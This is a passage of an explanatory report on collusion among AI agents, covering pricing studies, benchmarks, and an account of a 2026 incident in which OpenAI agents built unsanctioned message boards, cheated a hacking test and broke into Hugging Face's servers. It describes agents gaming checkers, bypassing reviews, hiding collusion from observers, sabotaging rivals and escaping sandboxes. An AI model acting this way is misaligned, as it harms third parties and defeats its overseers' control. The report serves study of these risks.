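Language models can reach high prices in hundreds of rounds rather than hundreds of thousands. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or that the rival was a computer. The agents could not send each other messages.

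Fish and colleagues ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. A shop owner could easily write either set without thinking about competition law, but both led to prices above the competitive level. The first set repeated the importance of profit and brought the sellers' combined profits close to those of a monopoly. The second mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, and it led to lower prices than the first.

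The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars, so Fish and colleagues tested whether this affected prices. They rewound the runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. These effects are modest, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so fear of retaliation is probably only part of the explanation.

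Cooperative training is an unlikely cause here, because Fish and colleagues collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024, well before companies began to publish methods for training language models as teams. They don't know what in GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars, but they suggest that models may learn this behavior from published writing about antitrust. They found similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

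It is less clear how far the result carries over to other settings. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions, but in only 29% of runs with the other instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), stable collusion took longer to reach with more sellers. Two language-model sellers took an average of 195 rounds, three took 208, and four took 542. Five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 rounds.

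Bichler and colleagues found that whether agents coordinate on high prices can depend on how a company deploys them. Agents that read the full price history and set one price per period kept prices high when competing with each other. Agents that read only summaries of their own profits, and chose a spread of prices every 25 periods, moved toward the competitive price. These agents had much less information to help them recognize or respond to a rival's restraint.

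When agents can talk, self-interest can lead to open agreements. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers in an auction with an optional chat channel and told each to maximize its own profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to fix prices, and some sellers took turns at winning. Another model scored each game from 0 to 10 for signs of illegal conduct, and the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures probably overstate collusion, because the judging model also condemned some ordinary price agreements between a buyer and a seller. But the agreements among sellers were clearly collusion. Models that ran simulated vending businesses have also formed cartels.

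### Copies that make the same choice

Two agents that run on the same model and face the same situation may make the same choice without any strategic reason. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), thirty agents started work on a game at the same time, and each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code). Eighteen of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop", so two agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to make something impressive, and over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

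Making similar choices can help or hurt agents, depending on what the situation rewards. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, they all wrote programs that asked for a slot about 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other still all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. In both experiments, the agents made similar choices but didn't cooperate in any useful sense.

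In a market, by contrast, sellers that make the same choice can all gain at the customers' expense. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, gave them the same wholesale price, and had each maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

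Anthropic attributes these pricing results to agents acting alike. That may be right, but self-interest would predict the same behavior, and Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the firms used different kinds of pricing agents. The queue is also ambiguous evidence, since even very different agents might crowd a scarce resource. The branch names are the clearest evidence that similarity leads agents to act alike, because no agent gains from choosing a name that another has taken. Researchers could measure how much similarity matters in a market by running the same pricing game with copies of one model and with a mix of models, then comparing how quickly prices rise.

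Agents with the same parameters can still fight when their goals conflict, as they did in the Dota 2 games. Anthropic had three agents on the same model translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or not at all.

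### A cheat that spreads

Agents can also come to act alike when one discovers something and the others copy it. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of them unsolved. A program checked the proofs. Google DeepMind gave the agents a public bulletin board, private messages, and a shared library that published every accepted proof. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and said that a proof that bypassed the check would earn nothing.

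In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found a gap in the checking program. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the program blocked four commands that could be used for cheating but still allowed agents to define their own notation. An agent could therefore make a hard theorem trivial by changing what its symbols meant, without changing its text. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

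The library published accepted proofs automatically, so Prover-theta did not have to tell anyone how to cheat. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found the fake proofs and worked out how they had been made. The scoring rules also rewarded speed. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and lose it to a cheater. One agent concluded from its peers' success that the warning against cheating was a bluff.

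Only a minority of the agents cheated. Google DeepMind classed 9% as exploiters, which ignored the ban, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before cheating. Another 62% never noticed the cheat. The remaining 24% protested by warning others, refusing to continue, filing bug reports or proposing repairs. One agent, Prover-rho, confirmed that the cheat worked but declined to use it and posted a public warning. The protests didn't stop the cheating, because the agents couldn't remove fake proofs and nobody was reading the complaints channel during the run. The same pattern appeared in independent runs.

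An agent could copy the trick without caring about any other agent. Each problem it took was one the others could no longer claim, so the cheaters were competing with each other as well as with the honest agents. The trick later spread through messages too, but this need not have been mutual help, since a warning can teach the method as well as a tip can, and prover-rho's public message named the notation trick. The sharp split between cheaters and protesters also shows that agents running on the same model don't always make the same choice. By then the agents had seen different things, and a small difference in what an agent had read or lost may have been enough to change its decision.

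### How trained cooperation differs

The pricing programs of 2020 learned to collude during training, but their coordination was still incidental because training rewarded each program only for its own profit.

Suppose both shops charge 8 euros and will close tomorrow. As before, staying at 8 earns a shop 200 euros, while dropping to 7 earns it 300 and leaves its rival with nothing. A seller trained only on its own profit should cut its price, since nobody can punish it later. Now suppose the sellers learned under team reward, with a share τ of each one's reward coming from the average of the two profits. Cutting the price then brings

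(1 − τ) × 300 + τ × 150 = 300 − 150τ,

which is less than 200 when τ is above two thirds. Sellers that learned with that much sharing would hold the high price on the last day, with no future and no threat to keep them in line.

On any earlier day, both kinds of seller would charge customers the same 8 euros. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look for behavior that self-interest, sameness and copying don't easily explain.

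A self-interested agent may give something up now if it expects to get it back later, as the sellers do when they pass up a day's extra profit. If nobody can return the favor, the sacrifice is much better evidence that the agent values another's success. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, the agents that cheated were trying to gain problems for themselves.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading models. They found that an agent asked to assess another might inflate its review if a bad one could get the other agent shut down, even though the reviewer had no obvious reason of its own to do so. This behavior could come from human writing about loyalty, or from training that made the model generally helpful, so it doesn't show that the model was ever trained for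 team reward. Similarly, a monitor that fails to report another agent may be protecting it, or may have overlooked the same flaw because both run on the same model.

**Seeking out other agents.** In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents built unsanctioned channels to reach one another. This goes much further than copies making the same choice without knowing about each other, or an agent copying a trick from a library without looking for a partner. It may reflect a general tendency to cooperate, but self-interested agents also look for partners when they expect to profit, as the sellers in the auction did. It would be stronger evidence of such a tendency if the agents then shared useful discoveries with others that can only compete with them.

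**Persistence when incentives change** is the most useful sign because researchers can test it directly, by removing the benefit of cooperating and seeing whether the cooperation stops. Self-interested sellers mostly stop, as the short-sighted programs in the 2020 study did. However, Calvano and colleagues trained new programs for each discount factor. If they had frozen a trained program's table and then changed the market, the program would have kept charging its old prices because it could no longer learn. Persistence is therefore informative only if the agent can notice that its incentives have changed, as a language model can when its instructions explain the new rules.

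These signs can help show whether an agent gives weight to others' success, but none is conclusive. Baker's agents cooperated mainly with partners that also cooperated, so trained cooperation can look like ordinary reciprocity. Even an agent that clearly cares about others may have acquired that concern from something other than team reward.

### Why the remedies differ

If self-interest causes the coordination, changing the incentives should weaken it. Garra tested three ways to do this with the DeepSeek sellers. A warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat, but some stayed above the competitive level. Expected damages, which rose with the amount a seller overcharged, brought prices close to that level. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for the larger market.

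Measures against human cartels often rely on self-interest in the same way, and Idowu and colleagues map such measures onto AI systems. Competition authorities, for example, let a firm escape its fine if it is the first to confess. Suppose an agent would receive a bounty B for reporting its partner, which would then lose an amount L. Ignoring any future profits from the scheme, a purely selfish agent would report for any bounty above zero. An agent that still acted as if the two shared reward would report only if

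(1 − τ)B + τ(B − L)/2 > 0, that is, if B > τL/(2 − τ).

At full sharing, the bounty must exceed the partner's whole loss. A bounty that easily breaks up a cartel of selfish agents might therefore fail against agents that have learned to value each other's results.

Fines and bounties would do little about eighteen agents that choose the same branch name. It makes more sense to vary the models and instructions, or to have something outside the group assign names and queue slots. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on shared rules. A forum might well have prevented the 2.4 million requests, but sellers in Anthropic's own pricing game used a private channel to agree on minimum prices almost immediately. A developer that adds a channel to solve one coordination problem can create another, so it should probably at least read what the agents write there.

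The obvious remedy for copying is to fix the checking program and review proofs before publishing them. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that this is enough, because agents can keep finding new gaps faster than developers close them. They would also let honest agents dispute proofs and would increase the penalties for repeated cheating. Cutting off communication would have slowed the cheating, but it would also have kept the agents that protested from seeing and exposing it.

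A disposition to help other agents is harder to remove because it stays with the model across tasks. It can reappear in the next task after a developer repairs one checking program or redesigns one market. If cooperative training created it, the developer would have to change what that training rewards, or supervise the agents on the assumption that they may help each other even when the task gives them no reason to.

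## How readily do agents in a cooperative system collude when tested?

When researchers give two members of a team a private channel, the pair's messages look somewhat more collusive, but on average they gain nothing measurable. Agents collude much more readily when it only requires a small favor, such as editing a file for a colleague without review or approving work they haven't checked. The rates vary widely with the model, the wording of the instructions and the rewards.

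### Measuring collusion in a shared task

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues tested agents on problems where researchers can work out the best joint result. In one, agents representing software engineers divide up tickets (small pieces of work). Each agent knows its own skills and costs, discusses the tickets with the others, and then claims one ticket or none. The team's score is the sum of the agents' scores, and it falls when two agents claim the same ticket. In the others, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies, and assistants arrange meetings.

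If x stands for all the agents' choices together and F(x) for the team's score, then

regret = F(x\*) − F(x),

where x\* is the best possible set of choices. Suppose agents A, B and C must each take a different ticket, and would earn these points:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The team scores highest when A takes ticket 2, B takes ticket 3 and C takes ticket 1, for 6 + 4 + 9 = 19 points. If A and B secretly agree to maximize their own combined points, A takes ticket 1 and B takes ticket 2, which leaves C with ticket 3. The team then earns 8 + 7 + 1 = 16 points, 3 below its best, so the regret is 3. A and B together earn 15 points instead of 10, while C falls from 9 to 1.

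Regret alone doesn't prove collusion, because a misunderstanding can also cause it. If A took ticket 3, B ticket 1 and C ticket 2 by mistake, the team would earn only 9 points and the regret would be 10. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also measure coalition advantage. They calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice, and check whether that amount is smaller for the coalition's members than for the others. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version, the members' average reward minus everyone else's. In the example, this is 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 with the secret deal and 5 − 9 = −4 under the best division. An honest division can also favor one side, so researchers need to see how the advantage changes when a coalition becomes possible.

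Nakamura and colleagues describe a colluding agent as one that gives weight λ to the coalition's goal and 1 − λ to the team's. A and B prefer their secret deal when

(1 − λ) × 16 + λ × 15 > (1 − λ) × 19 + λ × 10,

that is, when λ is above 3/8. Nobody sets λ directly in a language model. Researchers write the instructions and then judge from the agents' behavior how much weight they seem to give the coalition.

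### More talk than action

Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models under three conditions. In the control condition, all agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. In the prompted condition, the pair had the private channel and instructions to maximize their own joint reward. GPT-5.4 then scored the messages from 0 to 5 for collusion.

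With prompting, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion score rose by at least one point in 15. Without prompting, coalition advantage rose in 11 models, little more than chance would produce, and the collusion score rose by at least one point in 2. Averaged over all models, the unprompted private channel raised the collusion score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is compatible with no effect. GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage over 50 runs, but Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because it had already shown a large gain.

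Even the rise in collusive talk is weak evidence. In one unprompted message that Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests another for its partner, and adds that they should avoid duplicates. A good teammate would say the same thing in public. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

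Agents told to collude often planned to do so and then chose actions that didn't help their coalition. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". In one case, with agents running on Kimi K2, they let the colluders choose first to test whether other agents had been claiming the good tickets before them. The colluders still gained little, although better choices were available. The plans seem to have failed because the agents coordinated badly. In other cases, a pair gained an advantage without saying anything that looked collusive, so someone who reads only the messages can either overestimate or underestimate collusion.

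A coalition's success also depended on who was in it. In the hospital problem, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably achieved their goals, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. More aggressive instructions didn't necessarily help. In the ticket problem, simply asking agents to maximize the coalition's reward worked better than encouraging them in detail to deceive the others.

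Hagag and colleagues repeated the ticket test in September 2026 with different models and found no measurable coalition advantage with any model or communication layout. In one condition, the colluders earned less than the other agents. The ticket problem therefore looks like a poor place to find successful collusion, but these results don't show that agents are bad at colluding in general. In 30% of runs of a coding task in the same framework, colluding pairs carried out the attack the researchers had given them.

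### Accepting the means to collude

The secret-tools experiments tested an earlier step, whether agents would accept a secret advantage over other players. Most models accepted a private channel or hint even though they were told it was unfair. An agent that accepted a tool chose a partner, and the pair received the tool only if the partner also agreed. Besides the bluffing game, Zeng and Rudzicz used a game called Cleanup, in which four players collect apples that grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Players can also briefly freeze one another. After two players gained a secret tool, they kept earning rewards while the other players' scores largely stopped rising.

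Raising ethical concerns in the offer itself reduced acceptance the most. The larger models then accepted at most 16% of offers, but three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still accepted between 55% and 100%. Removing the instruction to maximize survival and points had a less consistent effect. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel every time. All eight models with publicly downloadable parameters accepted exactly as often as before.

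Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models in the bluffing game, with 50 offers for each combination:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

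The newer models refused unfair offers more often than most of the older ones, but the refusals largely disappeared when the wording was neutral. Someone who wanted agents to collude is unlikely to call the tool unfair, so the results with neutral wording are probably the better guide to practice. However, the players were rivals, so the results may not apply to agents trained to work as a team.

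*Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes a simulation closer to a real workplace, in which agents reviewed each other's code. The agents had an incentive to get code with a backdoor (a hidden way in) past their peers. Six of seven models submitted impaired code in 34.9% to 75.9% of attempts, while GPT-5 largely refused, submitting it in at most 10%. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also sent 29.2% to 38.5% of their review requests to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. This moderate preference needn't involve loyalty, because a saboteur that wants its code approved has a selfish reason to choose a reviewer that is likely to approve it.

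### Favors that nobody asked for

Tests from the second half of 2026 rely less on secret channels and explicit invitations. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two agents, Alice and Bob, worked on separate tasks in the same code. Each could edit only its own files, and changes to the other's files were supposed to go through a reviewer. Then the reviewer stopped responding. Bob could still make a change Alice needed in his files, but only by skipping the review. The agents shared no reward, and Bob never needed anything from Alice, so he couldn't expect a favor in return.

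At least one such favor occurred in 58.8% of runs on small artificial projects and in 95% of runs on real open-source code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favors on about 29% of the artificial tasks and GPT-6-Luna on about 70%, but on real code Claude had the highest rate, 89%. Just over half of the favors on the artificial tasks were voluntary, meaning that Alice had asked only the reviewer and Bob stepped in.

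Some tasks contained a trap, where the obvious change would break a service that belonged to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, but 43.7% of the favors on these tasks broke the service anyway. With Claude, the rate was at most 1.4%. The harmful favors fit this report's definition of collusion, even though the agents apparently meant only to help. The harmless ones are borderline, since they hurt nobody but still bypassed a review that somebody wanted.

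Choudhury and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6-Luna, which did favors on 86% of tasks in this part of the study. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, Alice complied, but Bob read her requests and still helped on 61% of tasks. When they told agents to edit only what their own task required, the favors stopped.

Favors also became rarer when they competed with Bob's own work. With 8 turns per task instead of 15, Bob helped on 43% of tasks, and with 4 turns he never helped. He had enough turns to help, since an explicit instruction to do so raised the rate to 87% under the same limit. Bob's behavior is consistent with an agent that gives a little weight to a colleague's success and helps when doing so takes little away from its own work, but also with a model that learned to be helpful to users and treats any visible request as something to answer.

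### Approving unchecked work

Shi, Zhang and Yang designed another recent test, in which two agents check each other's work over many rounds. An agent may approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of what the partner did. But the log is far too long to fit in the messages the agents can send, so the only permitted verdict is to reject. According to Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, the three researchers found that both agents approved their partner's work anyway at some point in 94% of runs across ten models.

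The scoring explains much of this. The game gives 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. If the partner is right with probability p, approval scores 10p points on average and rejection scores 10(1 − p). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that its agents were right about 87% of the time, so approval averaged 8.7 points and rejection 1.3. An agent that followed the rule repeatedly got feedback that its verdict was wrong. In the original runs, 98 of 100 agents on one model wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first approved work without the log.

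Cahyono tested whether such collusion would continue without a reward by letting pairs of agents start colluding and then telling them that rewards had stopped. The pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model, while pairs that had never received a reward never did. When he replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the remaining agent still approved in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, but the copy always rejected. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case.

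Collusion that persists after the incentive is gone may not come from training. These agents kept colluding because of what they remembered from the game, and the same models without those memories followed the rule. An investigator who wants to know whether training made agents cooperative should test fresh copies with no shared history.

The agents don't seem to have been protecting each other, either. Cahyono planted faulty work and let the agents send complete logs. Agents that had already colluded in two rounds approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to accept a summary as good enough under a rule they couldn't satisfy, which is much less serious than protecting a partner.

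### Why the tests don't reveal the source

In each of these tests, researchers supplied some of what collusion requires. Nakamura and colleagues supplied a private channel and, in the prompted runs, a motive. Zeng and Rudzicz supplied the tools, the code-review simulation rewarded sabotage, and Shi and colleagues' scoring favored breaking the rule. Choudhury and colleagues supplied the least, but they still took away the reviewer and left the forbidden shortcut open. The results show what agents tend to do once they have an opportunity to collude, but give little evidence of how often agents would create one themselves.

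The measured rates may also be too low, because some models behave differently when they think someone is watching. In the secret-tools study, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the private channel every time the offer was neutral but refused every time the offer mentioned an outside evaluator, even when told that the evaluator couldn't see its decision. Zeng and Rudzicz also asked agents that had accepted a tool whether they had accepted it. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a collusive tool, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did.

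A larger problem is that developers have published little about how much team training most of these models received. Researchers can't infer it from the collusion rate either, because a model that learned to help through team reward might collude just as often as one that learned by answering users' requests. Training can clearly change the rate, though. Luo and colleagues cut unchecked approval in one model from 65% of rounds to 1% by rewarding it for the evidence behind its verdicts.

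The four-turn favor test would be good for comparing copies of one model trained with and without team reward, because the ordinary model stopped helping in that test. If the team-trained copy kept doing favors when they competed with its own task, and the other copy didn't, the difference would be hard to attribute to general helpfulness.

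## What did AI agents do together in the incidents of 2026?

In the best-documented incident of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone built a message board, divided up the work of cheating on a cybersecurity test, and broke into another company's servers to look for clues. Some of them risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. Other OpenAI agents pooled answers on a German wiki, and in a British government test, agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

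### Two investigations of one incident

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published reports on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the whole incident, from training runs in May to the company's response after an alert on July 19. A longer technical report from OpenAI dates the main events. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, studied a shorter period, mainly July 7 to 13, in much more detail. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They did not investigate how the behavior arose in training.

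The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

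The figures for the size of the incident are probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. To check that the transcripts were nearly complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

### From a missing file to a break-in

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought shows that it didn't expect this to work.

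Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing packages. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information on the board, and a month later some of them took control of the package service. Heavy use by agents brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which wiped the board, although the leaders handling the outage didn't yet know the board existed.

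On July 7 and 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents were leaving each other messages again by the afternoon of July 8. Late that evening, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 started a separate board, which soon became the main one. The agent had worked on its task for hours and concluded that the specified flaw could never reveal the flag, so it posted a plea for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one of them reasoned. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realize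 that it had set the example and thought many agents had had the same idea at once.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. That was enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that OpenAI would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI wasn't running this second check, but many agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

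The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts datasets, and they hoped to find records of earlier attempts at the test or details of the scorer. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for the site that people had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them to the board. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, gained wide access and copied some private data and code. About 700 agents took part. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack.

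Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and nobody has publicly explained why. The eleven agents that investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were all gone by early that day. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on a different internal model later found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of the package service. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19. The next day, it linked the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

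From the evening of July 8 through July 13, about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. This was collusion, because OpenAI wanted to keep the agents apart and their cooperation harmed Hugging Face. Even the agents that helped each other look for legitimate solutions undermined a test of what each could do alone.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents using the board were mostly stuck. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

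Some of these tasks were probably impossible. It is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable, and ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the specified flaw. An agent with such a task could search for days without finding anything. It would often think of downloading another version of the program, which led it to the package service and then to the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason more.

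So many agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were hard, but that doesn't explain why they then helped each other. An agent that found the board could have copied the useful parts and gone back to its own task.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which let it run for longer. PHASEONE10841 passed on its work by sending the new agent a file of its findings. The new agent soon decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.

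The arrangement resembled an orchestrator with subagents, except that no developer had set it up and the agents could ignore their assignments. More than one agent acted as coordinator. The successor had only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other coordinators sent agents into separate "lanes". When one of them asked the rest to wait while it prepared to copy data, others reasoned that they should not proceed without its permission.

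Of the roughly 75,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could categorize, about half shared information or ideas and a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could "own" a job, ask for a HOLD, or post a VETO. One team had agreed that only one agent would write to a shared location. Then the team's file disappeared from that location, and the agent stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The missing agent later came back and thanked it.

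New habits could also spread from agent to agent. The first personal mailbox on the board, created on July 9, never received a message. About five hours later, a second agent seems to have invented mailboxes again because the main list had become too crowded. Other agents later copied the idea. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding digital signatures to their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages.

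But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another complained that a peer was clogging a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests". Several agents confidently predicted, from very little data, when their sandboxes would next reset, and they were wrong.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But by July 13 the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the imagined check. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

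The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described their message boards as several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that this made the agents sound too human and drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. A writer at Fortune (2026) thought the comparison helped people without technical training understand the incident. "Civilization" seems too grand a word for a few days of partly successful teamwork, although the agents did develop shared customs that OpenAI had not designed.

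### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. For example, an agent might try to bring down its own target program to see whether a modified, easier version would replace it. If that didn't work, the agent couldn't get the original back and would almost certainly fail. In another kind of experiment, an agent set up a script to post information about the scorer to the board after the agent submitted its answer. By then the agent would have stopped running, so it couldn't use what the others learned.

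The successor to PHASEONE10841 assigned some agents to be recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One recruit eventually sent back part of the command that started the scorer, after a dozen or more agents had offered it suggestions, files or fixes. Other volunteers were not heard from again. When one agent tried to force a reset of its sandbox and never reported back, others warned the board not to repeat the test.

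The pleas about "permadeath" and saving "hundreds" that Axios reported came from two separate experiments. In the first, the agent decided to run the test. In the second, an agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it that it had nothing to lose and asked it to honor its commitment. The agent reasoned that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go. Wijk and colleagues believe it went through with the test, but they aren't certain.

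The agents that made these sacrifices often believed they had little to lose. Any agent that had already seen its calculated flag believed that the imagined check would disqualify it, and the others called such agents "poisoned". One poisoned agent still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

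The agent that first proposed the scorer scripts made the same kind of calculation but reached the opposite conclusion. As its own submission approached, it estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance that its experiment would help at under 5%. It deleted its script minutes before submitting. By then, several other agents had tried the idea.

Even so, the experiments are the best evidence from this incident that some agents gave weight to others' success, because an agent whose run is over can't benefit from a returned favor. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which agents agreed to do the same job for each other, but these made up a tiny part of the traffic. In most cases, agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. The investigators also saw no sign of agents using others' results while avoiding useful work themselves.

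### Why agents said they joined the attack

When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon took part. To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each one gave.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
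| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or systems the group could share | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

The analysis agents judged that about 60 of the 100 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

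Only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others, so the attack is weaker evidence of concern for peers than the risky experiments are. The rest weren't necessarily selfish. Almost every agent on the board wanted a way past the same imagined check, so an agent that looked for one was working for both itself and the group.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers noted in its reasoning that a peer had already searched some of the records and found nothing. It carried on partly because it had budget left and could "help broader ecosystem". OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

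### Agents that hesitated and agents that refused

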